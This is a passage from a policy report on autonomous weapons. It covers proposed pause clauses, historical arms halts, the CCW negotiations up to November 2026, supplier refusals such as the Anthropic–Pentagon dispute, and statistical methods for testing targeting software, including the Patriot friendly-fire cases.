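| **6. Tests.** Tests may take place only on a closed range, with nobody in the area that the weapon could reach. | A party can declare a range in occupied territory or in waters that a rival also claims. |
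| **7. Records.** Each party will log every drone strike and send a hash of the record to a neutral body within 24 hours. | The neutral body cannot see strikes that a party leaves out, or tell a careful approval from a careless one. |
| **8. Inspections.** After a disputed strike, neutral inspectors may examine the wreckage and open the record. | Whoever holds the ground can delay them, and the drone may have erased its files. |
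| **9. Emergencies.** A party under armed attack may suspend clause 1 after giving public notice. | A party can provoke an attack, or claim one. |
| **10. Ending.** The pause lapses after two years unless the parties renew it. A type of weapon may leave early by passing a test agreed before the pause begins. If two independent teams confirm a breach, the other parties may suspend the same obligation for six months. | The agreed test may be too easy. Both teams may rely on the same misleading wreck. |

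## Acting alone, by treaty or through suppliers

A text like the sample pause has no effect until somebody adopts it. A government can stop on its own and invite its rivals to do the same, or it can seek a treaty. Companies can also refuse to supply software for certain weapons, whatever their government wants. Stopping alone is the quickest of these options, and governments have tried it with other weapons.

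### Four earlier halts

The closest precedent is the nuclear test moratorium, in which the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop and asked the others to do the same. They did not, and it resumed testing that autumn. In August, President Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union stopped too. The United States then carried out 37 tests in the seven weeks before that date. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and Eisenhower said that this released him from his promise but that he would keep it for the time being.

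Each government used its own words to renew its promise not to test nuclear weapons. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. More than 50 tests followed in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have begun preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests. President Kennedy said that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

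The moratorium lasted as long as it did partly because instruments can detect a large nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. Small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the Geneva talks stalled over how to inspect for them. The definition of a test was also a problem. American scientists at Los Alamos carried out dozens of experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which their government did not count as tests. Still, the talks that began with the moratorium led to the 1963 treaty, which banned all but underground tests.

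An army could more easily prepare in secret to break a pause on autonomous weapons, because it could write the software and store the drones without exploding anything. The lesson of 1961 is that a government should stay ready to resume, and the sample pause allows for this by letting research and testing continue.

President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological warfare for the United States on 25 November 1969. He limited research to defence and ordered plans for disposing of the stockpile, which the army had destroyed by 1973. His advisers thought germs unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, and then secretly expanded its own programme.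 In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had stopped.

Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons lasted at home and helped produce a treaty, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union, and the treaty had no inspections. His worry about cheap weapons applies well to attack drones, which weaker states and armed groups can afford. His other reason, that biological weapons had little military use, does not apply to drones, which generals consider very useful.

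The ban on blinding lasers came before any army relied on them. The Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently in September 1995, and on 13 October the CCW's first review conference adopted a protocol against their use and transfer. The protocol has been in force since 1998, and no army is known to have used such lasers on a large scale. Armies gave up little, because they could keep lasers for measuring distances and dazzling an enemy's sensors, even if these sometimes injure an eye by accident. However, the ban depends on what a laser was designed to do, and the CCW's experts declined to use that test for autonomous weapons.

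The most recent case concerns anti-satellite missiles. In November 2021 Russia blew up one of its own old satellites, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of this kind. More than 35 other states made the same pledge, and that December the UN General Assembly called on all states to do so by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against. No state carried out such a test in the three years after the US pledge. The United States gave up little by making the pledge, since it had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite with a missile. The pledge also covers only tests, so the United States may keep the missiles and use them in a war.

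| Halt | What stopped | What followed | Why autonomous weapons are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | All declared test explosions, on promises that each side renewed | The Soviet Union resumed almost without notice; a partial treaty came in 1963 | A software update is much harder to detect than a large explosion |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | American production and stockpiling | A treaty in 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly broke | Armies want the weapons |
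| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people | Little known use | The same drone can be lawful or banned depending on its software |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Destructive American missile tests | Dozens of states copied the promise, but not Russia or China | No debris cloud gives a breach away |

Three of these halts concerned something the government could easily do without. The exception, the test moratorium, was the only one that collapsed. A country at peace could imitate the 2022 pledge by promising not to field or use weapons that pick out people as targets. Such a promise would be clear and require little sacrifice, and allies might copy it. But the record gives little reason to expect a rival at war to follow.

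A promise that lapses if the rival breaks it gives the rival more reason to hold back than an unconditional one, provided that someone can detect the breach. Eisenhower's offer to suspend nuclear tests worked better than the Soviet one of March 1958 because it set a date for both sides to stop and talks opened the same day. The deadline also led to a rush of tests. A pause on autonomous weapons could lead to a similar rush to field them, so negotiators might do better to start the pause on the day they open talks than to set a date months ahead.

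### How the CCW talks reached November 2026

Governments have spent much longer on the treaty route. The parties to the CCW first agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 review conference then created the formal expert group. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles.

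The group's aim changed slowly in its later mandates. In December 2021 it was told to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). In 2023 its task became to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (CCW High Contracting Parties, 2025). The mandate of November 2026 is again to "elaborate", but this time the group is to elaborate the instrument itself.

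Support for a treaty grew faster than the group's mandate. In September 2025, 39 states jointly said that they wanted to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. The annual meeting of CCW parties that November took no action on their statement. Reaching Critical Will recorded that the meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. By August 2026 the number of states that wanted to negotiate had passed 70, including 66 CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to begin work on a protocol in November.

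During the conference, the Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is slightly stronger than Jurist's description of states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A state open to a treaty may still reject any particular draft, but 98 is a large number for a convention with 128 parties.

#### The last night in Geneva

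Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed it early in the week, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. The main source for what happened to the proposal is Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. His account is partisan in tone but precise about the wording.

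Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. The majority then made several concessions in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States, reducing the protocol to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

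At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given him no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

The expert group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that others might see it less positively. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, thought it only postponed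 the problem for two years.

The Swiss view has some merit. The experts now have a shared description of the weapons and permission to write a complete text, neither of which they had in 2021. But the hardest question is still open, and the states that kept it open will have another chance to block an answer in 2028. A draft that only restates the existing law of war would be an early sign of failure.

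#### What Washington and Moscow argue

According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. A voluntary norm can take effect immediately and change as the technology does, whereas a treaty might fix a definition that is out of date before it enters into force. The weakness of this position is that the United States already has voluntary rules and is revising them to move faster.

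Russia argued that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Its claim about the law is correct as far as it goes, since a drone attack on civilians is illegal whether a person or a machine chose the targets. Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules assume a person judges each attack, which is the gap the Red Cross and Sari disagree about. The rules also do not deal with escalation, because a lawful attack on a rival's warship can still start a larger war.

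#### What consensus does

The CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if none of its 128 parties objects. If each party had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass about 28% of the time (0.99^128). In practice, objections come mostly from the states with the most to lose, which are also the states whose weapons matter most.

This is also the best defence of the consensus rule. A treaty adopted over Russian and American objections would not bind Russia or the United States, while a protocol that passes by consensus at least has a chance of including them. The laser ban passed by consensus, but the great powers had already decided that they could do without the weapon, and a consensus rule cannot bring about that decision. The rule also lets a state that likes the present situation preserve it simply by waiting.

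### China's position in its own texts

China has a more favourable public position on a treaty than either Russia or the United States, although what it proposes to ban is very narrow. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides the weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and suggests prohibiting the unacceptable kind on the model of the blinding-laser protocol. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

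- it carries enough of a payload to kill;
- no person intervenes or controls it during the entire task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

The paper calls for a ban only on weapons with all five. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum calls this a remarkably narrow line, which China kept to through the 2025 sessions. Such a ban would not cover many of the weapons that China itself is developing.

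The Zaporizhzhia drone shows how narrow China's ban is. The drone was lethal, and nobody could have stopped it because it had no antenna. But its software looked for particular kinds of object, and there is no evidence that it went on learning after launch, so the ban would not cover it. The quadcopters in the reported "Terminator" attack come closer to meeting the criteria, since they were supposed to attack anything in their area, but the ban would not cover them either unless they learned in unexpected ways. Hardly any army would want a weapon that met all the criteria, because it would endanger its owner.

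In the Chinese paper, an acceptable weapon is always under human control, and people can suspend it at any time. The Zaporizhzhia drone doesn't meet this definition either, so it is neither acceptable nor unacceptable. The paper leaves each country to choose its own measures for weapons outside the ban, and warns that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence. If China instead proposed prohibiting every weapon that is not acceptable, the ban would cover weapons like the drone, and China would have one of the stricter positions in the talks.

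China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". China first wants consensus on working characterisations and on the scope of the rules. The expert group agreed on a working characterisation in September 2026, so China can no longer cite the lack of one as a reason to wait, but the scope of the rules remains unsettled.

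China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted a month later, describes the CCW as the most appropriate forum and asks states to balance military security with humanitarian concerns. Russia calls for a similar balance. As long as Russia and the United States object to negotiations, China can support a treaty in principle without showing how much it would accept. Treaty supporters could test China's position by asking which of the five characteristics it would drop.

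### A treaty outside the CCW

States that wanted a treaty have moved talks out of the CCW before, to forums where no single state could veto the text. After the CCW's review conference produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a ban. They signed it in Ottawa in December 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. Norway did something similar for cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bombs) after CCW talks stalled in November 2006, and governments adopted that treaty in May 2008.

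States can also get around a veto by taking a treaty to the General Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. The treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could do the same with the draft that the CCW's experts have written.

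Bode et al. (2023) argued that global rules on autonomous weapons were still possible, but only if a state or group of states was ready to lead a process outside the CCW. The seven states behind the November proposal are obvious candidates. Løvold thinks serious governments must now go elsewhere, though many may prefer to wait for the 2028 draft so that nobody can accuse them of abandoning the talks.

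Whether a treaty without the great powers would do much good depends on the weapon it covers. After the landmine ban, mines became harder to sell and to defend politically, even for some states that never joined. But the ban has weakened where states feel most threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they were leaving it because of Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty would face this problem from the start. States bordering Russia have good reasons to want drones that keep working when jammed, and they are unlikely to give them up if Russia does not.

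The treaty could still affect exports and investment, and give members' armies a common standard to train to. Members could also agree to inspect each other, which would test methods that rivals might later copy. The treaty would do very little at first to prevent accidental war between great powers, because the patrol boats most likely to fire on each other would belong to countries outside it.

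### Votes, declarations and summits

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the votes on them show where governments stand. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against, and China abstained. The Lieber Institute reports that 156 states supported a stronger resolution in November 2025 in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The United States joined Russia in voting against it, and China abstained again. Stop Killer Robots' autumn 2026 headline, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, suggests that the majority is still growing. The American change matters more than a few extra votes in favour, because the CCW cannot act without US agreement.

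In February 2023, the Biden administration offered a voluntary alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states endorsed it, but Russia and China did not. Endorsing governments agree, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI, to test systems for their intended uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These sensible practices resemble the Pentagon's own directive. However, the declaration does not pause any weapons, and it includes no way to check whether states follow it. An early version committed states to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left that out.

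A series of summits on military AI has lost the support of the United States and China. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including both of theirs, endorsed a call for responsible use. About 60 endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. These texts are voluntary, so both governments probably declined because they now see even a general promise as an unwelcome constraint.

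Voluntary texts are useful between allies, who can share test methods and agree on what their commanders must be able to switch off. Between rivals, they are a poor substitute for a pause, because outsiders cannot tell whether a government is overseeing its AI responsibly. Under the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing, by contrast, each side could see roughly whether the other had stopped.

### What suppliers can refuse

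Companies have sometimes tried to hold back military AI themselves. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let its contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went much further. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The company wanted to exclude use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, which made speed a priority, also told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such terms, and it refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop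 using the company's products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, which bars its products from military contracts.

#### The two sides' arguments

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a statement on 26 February that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but that the best current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. This was in effect a pause that would end when the supplier judged the technology reliable enough. Amodei also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can lawfully buy data about people's movements and web browsing, and AI can assemble it into a profile of almost anyone, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not rule out mass surveillance.

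The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that elected officials and the courts, not contractors, decide what the armed forces may do. Officials also worried that a company with its own limits on use might interfere with its model during an operation. Anthropic denied that it could switch off or alter Claude once the model was running on the military's classified networks.

The government has a good argument that it, and not its suppliers, should decide how the military uses what it buys. Few people would want an aircraft manufacturer to approve each bombing mission, and another company's moral judgment might well be worse than Anthropic's. But that is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company. It does not explain why Anthropic should lose other military business too. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential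 goods, to compel the company to supply Claude on his terms, which is hard to reconcile with calling the same product a danger to national security.

#### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts in March, because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

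The September ruling is a serious obstacle to setting limits through suppliers. A company's ability to monitor or change its model after delivery may now make it a supply-chain risk, but without that ability it can enforce a limit on the model's use only by going to court.

#### How easily a buyer gets round a refusal

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February deadline. Under the terms it published, its AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This is weaker than it sounds, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if the directive is later rewritten. The agreement's restriction of the models to data centres may matter more, because a drone whose communications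 are jammed could not reach them, although command software on a secure network could.

A refusal works as a pause only if every capable supplier joins in. Suppose, for illustration, that four companies can do the work and each independently has a 70% chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is then only about 24%. The companies could improve the odds by agreeing to refuse together, but that might break competition law. Even if they all refused, a government could still use a model that anyone can download.

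Refusals by the makers of large AI models would also not affect drones like those found around Zaporizhzhia, whose targeting software does not need a model like Claude. Hardware makers have had little success keeping their products out of the war. The Chinese company DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept buying its drones through third parties. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia that year, but its modules still turned up in the wrecked Russian drones.

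Supplier limits can do more good when the buyer wants them. A government that has decided to pause can write the pause into its contracts, require suppliers to disable target selection by default, and make them log any update that turns it on. The suppliers then have a duty to enforce the limit, and the officials who buy the software have a reason to check that they do.

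## Testing targeting algorithms before release

Delay makes autonomous weapons safer only if somebody uses the time to find their faults. Suppose an army wants a drone that searches for mobile rocket launchers and attacks any it finds. Its testers have to estimate how often the drone will miss a launcher and how often it will attack something else. A miss wastes a flight, but an attack on the wrong vehicle can kill civilians or start a crisis. The rate of wrong attacks is also harder to estimate, because they should almost never happen.

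### A test programme in order

Before anyone runs the software, the army has to write down what the drone must find, what it must never attack, and where and in what weather soldiers will use it. Testers can check a specification such as "finds six-wheeled launchers, with or without camouflage nets, on open ground in daylight", and commanders can see from it that nobody has checked towns or dusk. "Finds launchers" is too vague to be useful. The army should also set the highest error rates it will accept before testing begins. If it sees the results first, it will be tempted to pick a limit that the drone already meets.

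The cheapest tests use recorded pictures. Developers train the software on some of the images, and testers score it on the rest, the held-out data. Consecutive frames of a video are almost identical, so if one goes into training and the next into the test, the software can score well by memorising. Testers should therefore hold out whole flights, places and individual vehicles. They also need plenty of pictures of things that resemble launchers, such as timber lorries and mobile cranes. They should report results for each condition separately, because an average can hide poor performance in rare conditions. If 3% of the pictures show snow, a drone that is right 70% of the time in snow and 99.9% of the time elsewhere still averages about 99%.

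Modern AI makes this step more important. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that performance can fall sharply outside the training data, even because of differences that would seem irrelevant to a person. A model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Repeatedly tuning a model until it does well in European test areas may also make it worse in the tropics, even if its training data included tropical scenes. A partial remedy is for a separate office to keep a set of test images that the developers never see.

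Simulation lets testers try rare combinations, such as a launcher half hidden behind a school bus in fog, thousands of times in a night. In December 2025 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, urged the Pentagon to make more use of "digital twins", computer models that engineers update to match the real weapon. But a simulation includes only what its programmers thought of. Testers can check it by using it to predict the result of each live trial, and distrusting it wherever its predictions are wrong.

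In live trials, the drone carries a dummy warhead over a range with real launchers and lorries. Testers should record every object the software scored, including those the drone did not attack, because a lorry that scored just below the attack threshold is a warning that the drone might attack a similar one. The operators should be ordinary soldiers with standard training. Ranges may need new equipment for these trials. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests, has asked for investment to bring autonomous systems into trials that combine real aircraft with simulated weapons.

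Next, a separate team tries to fool the drone. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre describes a test that shows why. Engineers spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it unnoticed, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The detector had learned what walking Marines look like, so it missed Marines who moved differently or concealed themselves.

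The team should disguise launchers as harmless vehicles and harmless vehicles as launchers, since an enemy might want the drone to hit a bus. It should jam the radio link at every stage of the flight, feed the drone false satellite positions, and check whether it breaks off the attack as designed. Team members should know how the software works, because an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may learn this too, as Ukrainian specialists did from the Russian wrecks.

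A weapon can pass all of these tests alone and still be dangerous near other machines. Two rival patrol boats might each behave well until the other swerves. Testers have to put autonomous systems together, make one of them turn suddenly or fire a warning shot, and see whether the other fires. The rival will not share its software, so testers must write software for a range of plausible opponents, some aggressive and some passive. They should also include their own side's systems in these tests. Ten types of system make 45 possible pairs, so covering them all requires simulation.

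Testers have to repeat much of this after every update. Teaching a neural network to recognise launchers in snow changes numbers throughout the network, and may make it worse at telling launchers from cranes in summer. If an army updates its drones every week, its testers have time for little more than rerunning the pictures and simulations overnight and then flying a few live trials to test whatever changed.

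### How many clean trials are enough

If a weapon fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see no failures can calculate the value of *p* at which that chance falls to a low level, usually 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, so this value is roughly 3/*n*. It is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

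| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1 day |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 years |

A weapon that fails one time in seven could therefore still complete twenty perfect demonstration flights. Even 3,000 encounters without a wrongful shot would show only that a patrol boat wrongly opens fire in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. In the invented example, a rate of one in 1,000 led to an 18% yearly chance of an exchange of fire between two navies. Cutting that chance to 2% without relying on a person to stop the return fire would require a rate of one in 10,000, and it would take 30,000 encounters without a wrongful shot to show that rate.

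If testers see one failure, they need about 4,700 trials in total, instead of 3,000, to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. Even a good weapon may need this longer test, since one that fails only once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. Starting again after a failure would make it easier for a weapon that doesn't meet the standard to pass. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 trials has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure, but if its makers can change the software slightly and try ten times, the chance of at least one clean run rises to 40%, so whoever approves the weapon needs to see all ten results.

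The trials also have to be independent. If testers take 100 pictures on each of 30 flights, they have 3,000 pictures, but fog that spoils one picture from a flight probably spoils the rest. In the worst case they have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is nearly 10%. The trials also have to cover the conditions of the war, because adding more trials won't make up for leaving those conditions out.

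### When most alarms are false

Accuracy figures can be very misleading when targets are rare. Suppose a drone flags 99% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles, and that one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher. Among 100,000 vehicles, the drone would flag 99 of the 100 launchers, but also 999 of the 99,900 other vehicles. If it attacked all 1,098 vehicles it flagged, about 91% of its attacks would hit the wrong vehicle.

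Its manufacturer could still truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. Software that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

| Share of vehicles that are launchers | Other vehicles wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

The last row shows that, by the rule of three, proving a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials on harmless vehicles without a false alarm. An army might be able to run that many trials on a very large collection of pictures, but not in test flights.

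A second sensor raises the share of correct alarms from 9% to 91% if it is as good as the first, its mistakes are independent of the first's, and the drone attacks only when both agree. But a lorry carrying steel pipes may look like a launcher to both a camera and a radar, and then the second sensor adds little. Testers should therefore measure how often the two sensors make the same mistake. Judging by the top row, a simpler remedy may be to use the drone only where launchers are common.

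### What lawyers need from testers

Governments that have joined Additional Protocol I must also carry out a legal review. Under Article 36 of the protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the protocol but requires similar reviews under its own rules, including Directive 3000.09.

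Lawyers do not need test results to determine whether a treaty bans a weapon outright. For an autonomous weapon, it is harder to determine whether users can direct it only at military targets. An overall accuracy figure is not enough to answer this, so lawyers need error rates for particular objects in particular conditions. They also need to know what the weapon does when a match is doubtful, whether an operator can stop it in time, how far its blast reaches, and what the tests did not cover.

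Suppose testers find that a drone mistakes one civilian lorry in 5,000 for a launcher in open country, but one in 50 in towns, where walls hide part of the vehicle. In a town with 1,000 lorries, that would mean about 20 mistaken targets. Lawyers could approve the drone for open country and prohibit its use in towns. They could not do this if the testers had combined all the results into one number, so lawyers should help write the test specification at the start. If they wait until a review at the end, they may find that nobody tested the case that matters most legally.

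Article 36 is a fairly weak safeguard. It sets no acceptable error rate and prescribes no tests. Each government reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results, and few governments are known to conduct these reviews systematically. The protocol also does not specify when an update makes a weapon new. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews recommends a fresh review when a modification changes how the weapon functions, so the reviewing government must judge whether retraining has done that. A review also cannot determine whether a future attack will be proportionate, because that depends on what is near the target at the time.

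### The Patriot shootings of 2003

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. FlightGlobal reports that they destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March, killing its two crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Between the two shootings, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and fired on it.

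The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to a Ministry of Defence summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

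The inquiry found several contributing factors, including the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and the wide criteria for classifying missiles, according to the minister's statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament. The programmers had based those criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The inquiry thought the programmers should have based them on the known threat from Iraq, which is a fault in the specification rather than the radar. The battery was also in what FlightGlobal calls "autonomous mode", which here meant that it lacked its full communications equipment and a wider picture of the airspace.

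The inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, and found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. Hawley (2007), an Army Research Laboratory psychologist, says in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that they had less than ten seconds. The difference matters because only the longer estimate leaves enough time to telephone someone.

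In the second case, the software classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) attributes the original alarm to a false radar track, possibly caused by interference between Patriot radars. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently without realising that one battery was set to fire automatically, and that battery fired. On Scharre's account, nobody decided to shoot at the American pilot, unlike in the British case, where the crew died because people accepted a machine's mistake.

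The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Of nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, it counted eight as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But two of the 11 engagements by American batteries, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Patriot could do well against missiles and still have this share of errors because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so the two errors amount to one in about 20,000 flights. To show beforehand that the rate per flight was lower than that, testers would have needed some 60,000 flights without a wrong engagement, more than the war contained.

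The board found that the identification equipment performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships shared too little information. It also criticised the largely automatic way of operating. The Army had designed it for heavy missile attacks and trained crews to trust the software, but the crews faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training aimed mainly at ballistic missiles had let other skills fade.

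The most useful finding for testers comes from Hawley, who reports that nobody tested whether Patriot crews could catch the system's errors. Earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but its developers assumed that the crews would notice. Testers concentrated on hardware and software, and officials tended to dismiss mistakes by crews as a training problem to fix later, then did not fix it.

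After the friendly-fire shootings of 2003, the Army wrote new software and tested it in 2006. Similar incidents were still common in the test, and the crews had completed their training courses without reaching the required standard. The request to release the software nevertheless contained what Hawley calls the usual "all is well with the system" comments. A test can reveal a fault and still make no difference unless somebody has the authority to stop the release.

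### Faults that appear after release

Even careful testing misses some faults because the tests are shorter or more orderly than combat. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A 1992 audit quoted in The Register (2004) found that a software fault made the tracking calculation less accurate the longer the computer ran, and the battery had been running for over 100 hours. The computer's clock was wrong by about a third of a second, and a Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time. Testers would have missed this fault if they had restarted the computer every morning.

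Enemies also respond to a new weapon. A drone may resist all 30 decoys the test team devised, but the enemy needs only one that the team did not think of, and will keep looking for it. In Ukraine, a test result from the spring may be a poor guide to how a weapon will perform in the autumn. Armies there have reason to test quickly and often, even if each round is small.

If a weapon keeps learning after release, its earlier tests can become out of date, as Wallach noted. The enemy might also influence what it learns, for example by driving launchers around under the covers of civilian lorries until the software associates the covers with launchers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that performance may also drift in ways operators cannot detect. The simplest precaution is to freeze the software at release and retest anything it has since learned as an update.

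Simmons-Edler and colleagues also suggest that governments may seek out conflicts in which to test these weapons because they learn too little from test ranges. A less drastic option is to release a weapon to one unit first and compare the weapon's field records with its test results. If doubtful matches are twice as common in the field as on the range, field conditions probably differ from those in the tests, and the army can withdraw the weapon before it misidentifies a target. This works only if the weapon transmits or saves its records, which the cheapest attack drones don't do.

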